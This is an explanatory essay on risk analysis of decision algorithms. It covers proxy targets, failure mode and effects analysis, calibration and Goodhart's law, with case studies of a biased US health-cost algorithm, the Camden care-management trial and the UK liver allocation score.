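# Risk analysis of algorithmic decisions: how data analysis can fail to serve human goals

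## How risk analysts examine a decision algorithm

A decision algorithm is a procedure that turns recorded facts about a person or case into a score, ranking or recommendation that an institution acts on. Hospitals use these algorithms to pick patients for extra care, transplant services use them to order their waiting lists, and lenders use them to approve or refuse applications. Welfare offices use them to look for fraud, and child-protection agencies use them to choose which families to visit. Some are a few lines of arithmetic, while others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from patterns in past records.

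Decision algorithms all work on something measurable, and the measure can differ from what people want. A hospital wants healthier patients, but its records contain bills, diagnoses and test results. Risk analysis, the study of what can go wrong in an activity and how to manage it, offers a way to find such gaps before they do damage. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Fundamental Principles* (2020) sets out two tasks for the field: producing knowledge about the risks of particular activities, from engineering to medical treatment, and developing the concepts and methods for doing so.

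The society's journal, *Risk Analysis*, has devoted two special issues to AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, introduced the April 2025 issue and described how risk analysts both study the threats that AI poses and use AI in their own work. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, used machine learning on US Coast Guard records to predict maritime accidents from near misses. Macrae interviewed 40 people who develop, manage or regulate AI in healthcare about how it can fail. Paté-Cornell warned that an automated recommendation may reflect an attitude to risk that the people affected do not share. The same editors introduced the *Second Volume of the Special Issue* in March 2026. That month the journal also published a survey of 396 patients by Wang and colleagues, who estimated how much weight patients give to different risks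 of medical AI. Data quality and privacy each received about 30% of the weight, while the way an algorithm reaches its conclusions received less than 1%.

### Three questions and a fourth

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

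R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Engineers often reduce risk to one number. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft teaching text, gives the common formula, which multiplies the probability of an undesired event by its consequences and expresses the result in units such as euros per year. Adding up these products over all possible outcomes gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading as a definition. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand injuries has the same expected loss as one certain injury, but few people would treat the two alike. They preferred a curve that plots, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much, and they kept different kinds of damage separate. Keeping them separate suits decision algorithms, which often benefit some people and harm others.

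Critics of a major American study of reactor safety had said that nobody should trust its result, because no list of scenarios is ever complete. In their paper, Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are always incomplete, but replied that any alternative to building a reactor also needs a risk analysis, which will be just as incomplete. Incompleteness is therefore no reason to prefer one option over another. They proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability the evidence supports for it.

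Risk analysts use "probability" to mean a measure of a state of knowledge and "frequency" to mean the result of repeated trials. Two analysts may both put the probability of an accident at 5%, even though one studied ten years of good records and the other guessed. The US National Academies' *Understanding Risk* therefore adds a fourth question, "How certain is this knowledge?", to the original three.

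The Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven (2010) defines risk as events, their consequences and the uncertainty about both. In the later paper *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven writes a probability as P(A | K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K. Aven points out that an assessor can always produce such a number, but must also report how strong K is. Analysts commonly grade the knowledge as weak, moderate or strong by asking whether the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data exist, experts agree and anyone understands the process well enough to model it. On this view, food is safe if the judged probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge supporting that judgment is strong enough.

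### From goal to outcome

Choosing between actions requires judging how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as predicting what will happen. A 30% chance of rain may justify moving a wedding indoors but not cancelling a football match.

Analysts also need to distinguish the goal from the target. The goal is the outcome people want from a decision. The target, which programmers also call the label, is the recorded quantity that an algorithm predicts or optimises. A proxy is a target that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial care about new crimes, but no database holds every crime, so designers have used re-arrests as the target. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that arrest rates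 differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict arrests well but crime badly. They also give the example of medical cost used as a proxy for health.

Risk analysts ask who chose the algorithm's target and how. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) recounts a study of data scientists at work, in which Passi and Barocas found that the choice involves judgment and negotiation. The choice can also displace the policy it was meant to serve. Participants quoted in the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) complained that machine learning's need for discrete, measurable outcomes limits what counts as important.

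In an invented example, a city has 1,000 residents over 80 who live at home. A part-time nurse can make 170 visits a year to prevent falls by removing loose rugs, arranging handrails and reviewing medicines. The city is considering using a model to choose whom the nurse visits.

The analyst starts by writing down the goal and whose goal it is. The city wants fewer injuries, the ambulance service wants fewer calls, and some residents mainly want to stay independent and have no strangers in the house. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* also starts a risk assessment by defining the system's exact purpose and limits, and warns that this is hard for AI because its surroundings often have no clear boundary. Coston and colleagues suggest asking the officials what they would ask an oracle who knew the future. Here the question might be, "Will this resident suffer an injury from a fall next year if the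 nurse does not visit?" The words "if the nurse does not visit" make the answer a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would happen to the same person under a particular decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision.

Analysts then compare the model with current practice, in which family doctors refer patients they think are unsteady. The doctors also make mistakes, but the model has to do better than they do. Not using an algorithm can also harm people. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection experiment in which children came to less harm when workers had an algorithm's support. An assessment can also be biased in favour of release. Coston and colleagues criticise checklists that cover only whether a team has completed every step before release, because they leave out whether the algorithm should be released at all.

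With the alternative on paper, the analyst traces the chain:

goal → target → data → score → threshold → action → outcome

In the city, the goal is fewer injuries, and the target is an ambulance call for a fall within twelve months. The model uses data from health and ambulance records to give each resident a score, the estimated probability of such a call. The action is a visit to residents who score above a threshold, and the outcome is what then happens to them. Each step from goal to outcome relies on an assumption that may be false.

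Coston and colleagues sort many of the ways a decision algorithm can fail to serve its purpose into three groups. Target misalignment is a gap between the outcome a model predicts and the one that matters for the decision, such as between re-arrest and crime, or between ambulance calls and injuries. It also occurs when a decision serves several aims and the model covers only one. Attribute misalignment means that the inputs have no plausible connection with the outcome, as in attempts to "predict" criminality from photographs of faces. Population misalignment means that the data describe different people from those the algorithm will score. Kallus and Zhou found an example in records of New York police stops, where a model could have equal error rates across groups among the people police had stopped but unequal rates among all residents.

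Past decisions can also distort the data, a problem known as decision dependence. If last year's visits prevented falls, frail residents who had a visit will look safe in the records. A model trained on those records will rate similar people as low risk, and they will lose the visits that prevented their falls.

The steps after the score deserve as much attention, because people act on scores in ways that designers did not plan. Bier and colleagues' page on the special issue also mentions a forthcoming study of "agentic loafing", in which clinicians stop using AI as a tool and simply approve its judgments. A nurse's supervisor could start approving the list of addresses in the same way.

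### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers list the breaks using failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. For each part of a system, they write down how it could fail and what would follow. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (where 10 means that nobody would notice in time). They multiply the three scores and deal with the failures in order of the result, highest first. Part of the sheet for the city's model might look like this:

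| Link | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to target | A relative drives an injured resident to hospital, so no ambulance call exists | The model ranks similar residents low | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Target to data | Earlier visits prevented falls | Frail residents look safe and lose their visits | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Action to outcome | The nurse recommends handrails and nobody fits them | The resident falls anyway | 7 | 5 | 3 | 105 |
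| Data to score | A clerk swaps two residents' medicine lists | The nurse advises a dangerous change of medicine | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Threshold to action | An address is out of date | The nurse wastes a trip | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

The missing ambulance calls have the highest score, largely because they are so hard to notice. If the city telephoned a random sample of residents every three months to ask about falls, the detection score might drop from 8 to 3 and the product from 336 to 126. The distortion from earlier visits would then become the most urgent item. A team repeats the scoring after each remedy.

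The method has a known weakness, visible in the bottom two rows, where a rare error that could kill someone and a common nuisance both score 40. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence for this reason, and the problem is worse here because the scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 does not mean twice the harm of a 4. Many engineers therefore review every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. The scores must also be based on some experience. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply failure-mode thinking to human extinction and decline to assign occurrence or detectability scores.

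Collier, Gruss and Abrahams tested whether ChatGPT and other language models could fill in the sheet, and asked safety experts to judge the answers. Bier and colleagues summarise the answers as inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic. Collier and colleagues still thought the models useful for a first list that experts would then correct. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the finding is a poor guide to what current ones would produce.

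### Counting the errors

The analyst needs to know how often the model errs and whom each error hurts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents would have a fall that brings an ambulance if nobody visited them, and the threshold selects 170 people.

| | Would have an ambulance call | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| Below the threshold | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
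| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case it misses. The model finds 80% of the people at risk, but fewer than half of those it flags (80 of 170, or 47%) would have had a call, which is normal when the outcome is uncommon. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right about 890 of 1,000 people (89%), while a rule that flags nobody would be right about 900.

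The table describes one threshold. To judge the score across all thresholds, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. There are 90,000 such pairs in the city (100 times 900), and an AUC of 0.9 means that the model puts 81,000 of them in the right order, counting ties as half. Ordering each pair by coin flip would get 45,000 right on average, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5.

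AUC depends only on how the model ranks residents. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the residents given a 20% chance of a call should turn out to have one. A score can have either quality without the other. If a programming error halves every probability, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated. If the model gives all 1,000 residents a probability of 10%, it may be right on average, but it can't help anyone choose among them.

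Calibration matters once analysts weigh harms, because the harms set a cut-off for the predicted probabilities. If a missed fall does 10 units of harm, an unnecessary visit does 1, and a visit always prevents the fall, the city should visit anyone whose probability of falling exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If unnecessary visits do 5 units of harm, because residents find them humiliating, the cut-off rises to 5/(5 + 10), or about 33%, even though the predictions are the same. Someone has to decide how much an unwanted visit harms a resident, because it can't be measured from ambulance data.

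The assumption that visits work matters even more. With harms of 10 for a missed fall and 1 for an unnecessary visit, doing nothing results in 1,000 units of harm. The threshold in the table reduces this to 290, from 20 missed falls and 90 unnecessary visits. If a visit prevents only one fall in five, the nurse averts 16 falls instead of 80 and the total harm is 930, even though the AUC is the same.

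All these figures count ambulance calls, which are the target. Suppose that another 40 residents will injure themselves and go to hospital in a relative's car, and that the model flags 5 of them. The other 35 appear in the table as true negatives, which count as successes. Measured against the goal, the model finds 85 of 140 injured residents, or 61%. Suppose also that the family doctors, with the same 170 visits, would have found 50 of the ambulance cases and 30 of the others. The model then beats the doctors by 80 to 50 on the target but only by 85 to 80 on the goal, and a city that looked only at its ambulance records would not see the smaller difference.

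Finally, analysts state what remains uncertain. Aleatory uncertainty comes from natural variation, so no record will reveal whether a given resident will trip on a given Tuesday. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as whether the visits work, and a trial could reduce it. *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (Gray, 2024) proposes that algorithms themselves include such gaps in their computations. For the human report, analysts can use a checklist by Aven to check whether they have assessed the strength of their knowledge, included that assessment in the description of the risk, and tried to improve their knowledge where it was weak. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) notes that an analysis can draw only on the knowledge available at the time. Much relevant knowledge emerges later, so surprises will still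 occur.

### Selecting on a noisy measure

A target can track its goal quite well and still disappoint when people use it to pick the extremes. Let V be the thing people want, and let U be the measure they have, with

U = V + e

where e is error. Suppose that V and e are independent and that each follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of U is then 2, and the covariance of U and V is 1. The best estimate of V for a given U is the covariance divided by the variance, times U:

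E[V | U] = U/2

Someone who measures 4 has, on average, a true value of 2, and the rest is lucky error.

The top 1% of a normal distribution averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of U is √2, or about 1.41, so a group selected as the top 1% by U averages about 3.77 on U and half of that, 1.88, on V. Selecting the top 1% by V itself would give an average of 2.67 on V. Selecting by the noisy measure U therefore achieves about 71% of the possible gain, and that gain appears twice as large as it is.

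Stricter selection widens the gap. The top 0.1% by U average 4.76 on U and 2.38 on V, whereas selecting directly on V would give an average V of 3.37. V still rises as selection gets stricter, so under these assumptions selecting by a noisy proxy loses some of the possible gain but is never worse than picking at random. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the error. If extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of V, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and the people who get them are on average hardly better than anyone else.

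Noise is one route to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguished four forms:

- Regressional: choosing the highest values of a measure also chooses favourable errors, as in the calculation above.
- Extremal: selection reaches values so unusual that the ordinary relation between measure and goal no longer holds there.
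- Causal: someone changes the measure by a route that does not affect the goal, as the city would if it cut ambulance calls for falls by making ambulances harder to summon.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn what the measure is and adapt to it, like a care company that tells its clients to ring for an ambulance after every stumble so that they qualify for a visit.

Better measurement reduces the regressional form but may not reduce the others. Even a perfectly accurate count of ambulance calls would fall if the city made ambulances harder to summon, and would rise if the care company coached its clients. To detect those failures, the city needs evidence from outside the ambulance records, such as its telephone survey or hospital admissions for broken hips.

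## Health spending used as a measure of health need

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with several long-term illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a family doctor, in the hope of preventing crises and the hospital bills that follow. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

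The programme was meant to look after people with complex health needs, but the software scored patients by their predicted medical spending. It used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total spending in the next year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the family doctor received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

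### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers can rarely look inside a commercial product. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, for people whom a large academic hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured. They compared Black and white patients with the same score and asked how ill each group was in the year that the score was meant to predict. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, the two averages would match:

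E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here H is a measure of health and R is the risk score. Average health at the same risk score differed between Black and white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 26% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Decision dependence could have affected the comparison, because the programme might have improved the health of people with high scores, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of this kind.

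The researchers simulated a score without the gap to show how the gap affected access. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Those two percentages, the study's best-known result, are easy to misread. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had produced its scores, which no software could have used in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sick white patients who had missed the threshold. The 46.5% therefore indicates how large the gap was, but a hospital could not expect to reach it by buying better software.

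### How an accurate forecast can misjudge need

Carol and Denise are invented patients with the same four chronic illnesses. Carol lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave. She sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $4,000 a year per illness, or $16,000 in total. Denise loses wages whenever she sees a doctor and needs two buses to get there, so she skips many appointments. Her care costs $2,000 a year per illness, or $8,000 in total. The software predicts both totals exactly. If the threshold for assigning a nurse is $10,000, only Carol gets one.

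Another patient, Frank, has Carol's easy access to care but only two illnesses. His care also costs $8,000, so he and Denise have the same score. An auditor who checks the scores against bills will call the software well calibrated, because people with a predicted cost of $8,000 do cost $8,000, whoever they are. The auditor would have to check medical records to find that Denise is twice as ill as Frank. A more accurate cost model would not help, because these forecasts are already perfect. If spending is C = aH, where H is the number of illnesses and a is the amount spent per illness, then H = C/a. At any given score, patients whose care costs less per illness are therefore sicker.

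The hospital's records had the same pattern in a milder form. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, with less spent on surgery and specialist care and more on emergency care and dialysis. Comparing only average spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients in the sample cost more overall than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more active illnesses (1.9 against 1.2).

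Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, work and childcare, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how far those patients trust doctors. They cite an experiment in Oakland, California, in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Removing race from the software's inputs could not correct the difference, because it was already in the spending that the software learned to predict.

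### Choosing another target

Cost was a defensible choice. In the Scientific American article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. Saving money was also one of the programme's aims. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

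To test how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, using records not used in training.

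| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions would nearly double the share of Black patients in its top group, and the patients in that group would account for more of the illness. The hospital would be somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs, which a care programme might reduce. The top group would account for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% before the switch.

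Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had ignored the doctors and drawn patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the people with the worst predicted health.

Counting chronic conditions is a better target than spending, but it probably has a milder form of the same fault, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with diabetes. Researchers who rely on earlier diagnoses instead of blood tests will miss people who don't know they have the disease, and so will underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less often. If Denise has a fifth illness that nobody has diagnosed, a model trained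 on chronic conditions will miss it too.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then changed only the software's target, to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this in a trial version and said they hoped to include the improvements in a future release.

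The article did not name the software, but New York State officials identified it as Impact Pro, developed by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019 the heads of the state's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results "unlawful in New York" regardless of intent. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) reported that the officials also objected to using past spending to decide who needs care.

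There is little evidence about recent practice. In December 2024, Coots and colleagues still described predicting future medical expenses as "a common strategy" for choosing patients, but they cited the 2019 article for this, so their statement is weak evidence of how many health systems have since changed what they predict.

### When extra inputs make a score worse

If a hospital has no better target than spending, giving its model more data about each patient can worsen the model's predictions of need. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved that extra data can have this effect when a model is trained on a flawed target, and they explain why with an example from criminal justice. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share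 of offenders, so the same record probably reflects fewer offences. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself, the person from the heavily policed area is less likely than the other to commit another crime but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its forecasts of arrest and worsens its forecasts of crime.

Let Y be the goal and Y′ the target. X stands for the inputs already in the model, and Z for an extra input that someone proposes to add. Suppose that

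Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Suppose that, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with more of the target but less of the goal, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out gives predictions that are at least as close to the goal, measured by average squared error. The proof assumes that, for any given X, the model's prediction is linear in Z. If the target differs from the goal only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds, and extra inputs do no harm on average.

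Analysts can calculate the relation between Z and the target from their data, but not the relation between Z and the goal, because they have not recorded the goal. They have to infer that relation from what they know about how the records were produced, or measure the goal directly in a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also suggest simulating the goal under a range of assumptions and checking whether the choice of inputs changes.

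They then tested the idea on care management, using an artificial data set that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the hospital's records without exposing patients. Both models predicted cost. The larger one used 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past spending, while the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital could make this change without collecting new data, but it would need to test on real records how much the change helps.

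### Testing for the wrong target

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that developers could run before release. In psychology, a depression questionnaire has discriminant validity if its answers track depression more closely than they track something else, such as anxiety. To test an algorithm, an analyst names at least one outcome that it may legitimately predict and one that it should not, such as race. The analyst then recalibrates the score separately for each outcome and measures the prediction error for each person. The algorithm passes if the errors are clearly larger for the outcome it should not predict. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the algorithm.

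Coston tried the test on a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of the students, it predicted race more accurately than first-year grades, final grades or success in the bar exam. A second model, which Coston had trained to conceal race, also failed.

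The test can mislead when an outcome is very common or very rare. In the law school data, 93% of students were white. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% chance of being white, and its average error on the logarithmic scale would be about 0.25. For an outcome that half the students have, such as above-median grades, the error of an equally uninformed model would be 0.69. Recalibration does not remove this difference, so a useless score can appear to predict race better than it predicts grades.

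The original model's AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades. This supports Coston's concern. The second model supports it less strongly, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16).

Coston also stresses that a score can pass an audit while predicting a poor measure of the goal. The care-management software, for example, was built to predict spending, so it could have passed an audit that treated spending as a legitimate outcome and race as a forbidden one. To catch the error, the auditor would have had to suspect that spending was a poor measure of health need.

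### Need and benefit

Illness may not be the right target either. The programme is meant to make people healthier, but a visiting nurse may be unable to help some very sick patients, and might keep a less sick patient out of hospital. The benefit to a patient is the difference between their health with the programme and their health without it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid the harder task of estimating this difference by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. School dropout warnings rely on the same assumption.

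A randomised trial in Camden, New Jersey, cast doubt on that assumption. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers ran a programme for people who kept returning to hospital, and it became a national model after Atul Gawande described it in *The New Yorker* in 2011. Eligible people made up less than 0.5% of the city's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. The Coalition found them through daily hospital records. Each had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months, had two or more chronic conditions and faced other difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or a long list of medicines. After they left hospital, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

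In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Those in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 telephone calls. Within 180 days, 62.3% of them were readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7% of those given usual care. The results rule out a reduction in readmissions of more than about 6 percentage points, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

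Patients could enrol in the programme only if they had recently been admitted to hospital, so the share with an admission in the six months before enrolment was 100% by design and could only fall. In the six months after enrolment it was 38 percentage points lower, which would have made the programme look very successful if there had been no comparison group. When the researchers instead used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the share appeared to rise by 29 percentage points.

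Most of the apparent success was regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme measurement to be closer to average the next time. The earlier calculation for selecting on a noisy measure applies here, with V as a patient's usual hospital use and e as one year's good or bad luck, such as an infection or a fall. If patients are selected for being 4 units above the mean, luck accounts for half of that excess on average. If luck does not carry over, they will average only 2 units above the mean the following year, even if nobody helps them. Software that predicts next year's spending can allow for this when it selects patients, but a hospital that judges its programme by comparing those patients' bills before and after will still see savings that the programme did not produce.

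*Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a Dutch trial with similar patients, describes one way to deal with the problem. Groups of patients start the programme at different times, after two to eight months of observation, so the researchers can see how far the patients' use of care falls before any help begins.

The Camden result left open whether the programme's idea was wrong or had been carried out badly. The Coalition intended patients to receive a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, but only 28% had received both on time. Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024), in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, examined the records of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which covered 561 of the patients. Within 14 days of leaving hospital, 42% of those in the programme had seen a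 doctor or nurse at an outpatient office, compared with 27% of the others. They still had no significant reduction in readmissions or emergency visits, so improving access to care was apparently not enough. Jeffrey Brenner, who founded the Coalition, had offered a similar explanation when the first results came out. He said "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially," and that patients also needed housing and other support.

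Trials of other care programmes for people leaving hospital, mostly with older patients who had less complicated lives, found 15% to 45% fewer readmissions. Both the patients and the programmes differed, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that benefit rises steadily with need.

In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for the Coalition, looked for patients in the Camden trial who might have benefited from the programme. They used information from before the random assignment to predict who would take an active part, then compared similar patients in both arms. Among the 20% most likely to take part, 19% of programme patients were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 31% of control patients. The difference at 180 days, the trial's main measure, was not statistically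 significant. Because this group had only 156 patients and there were several outcomes to choose from, the result is a hypothesis for another trial to test. These patients averaged 2.0 hospital admissions in the previous six months, compared with 2.7 for everyone in the trial, so a programme that gave priority to the heaviest users of hospitals would have tended to rank them lower.

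## Organ allocation: a short time horizon and unwanted incentives

Unlike the Camden programme, which selected people by need, the UK's system for allocating donated livers estimates how much each patient would benefit. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked adults on a national waiting list each time a suitable liver becomes available. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors there generally chose the sickest patient.

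The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three aims that the health service considered. Allocation by need puts the sickest first, so that fewer people die waiting. Allocation by utility favours whoever will live longest after the operation. Allocation by benefit favours whoever gains the most extra life from it, and the service chose this one. The web page NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two expected results: more years of life from each donated liver and fewer deaths on the list. (NHSBT is NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme.)

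### How the score works

The official policy, NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), defines a patient's Transplant Benefit Score as expected survival with the liver on offer minus expected survival without a transplant. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient (including age, type of disease, and blood tests of liver and kidney function) and 6 about the donor. A patient's score therefore differs from one liver to the next. NHSBT offers the liver to the highest scorer whose blood group is suitable and whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's, and moves down the list if that patient's doctors decline.

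Both survival estimates stop at five years:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

If a patient's chance of being alive falls steadily from 100% today to 80% in five years, it averages 90%, so the expected time alive during that period is 4.5 years. Each side of the subtraction is capped at five years, or 1,826 days, for every patient.

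The score selects the recipient in only a minority of liver transplants from deceased donors. It covers only livers from donors who died of brain death, while local centres allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Children, emergencies and some other groups also take priority over the main adult list. When a liver reaches that list, a random draw sends one in ten to people with "variant syndromes", who queue by waiting time. These are conditions such as unbearable itching that make life miserable but are not necessarily fatal soon. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, surgeons performed 6,623 transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025, and about 2,400 of them followed an offer to a patient whom the score had selected.

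### What the five-year limit leaves out

Two invented patients show how the limit can reverse a ranking. Aisha is 28 and would live 25 years with a transplant and 2 without. Brian is 64 and would live 8 years with a transplant and 1 without.

| | With transplant | Without | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 25 years | 2 years | 23 years | 5 − 2 = 3 years |
| Brian | 8 years | 1 year | 7 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

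Brian gets the liver, although Aisha would gain more than three times as many years from it. With a limit of H years, where H is between 8 and 25, Aisha's gain is H − 2 and Brian's is 7, so Aisha's gain is larger when H exceeds 9. A ten-year limit would have been long enough for Aisha to get the liver.

Real scores follow the same pattern. Researchers applied the scoring model to data from 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed. The older and younger groups were equally ill on UKELD, the British index of liver disease severity, which uses blood tests. Their scores were far apart, as the medians show:

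| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost everyone does well for five years after a transplant, so the forecast of survival after transplant hardly distinguishes one patient from another, and need decides the order. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the system mostly measures need, even though its designers had presented the survival forecast as its main advance. In the Edinburgh data, some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

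Decision dependence may also make the second row inaccurate. Doctors give the sickest patients transplants as soon as they can, so the records seldom show how long those patients would have lived without one.

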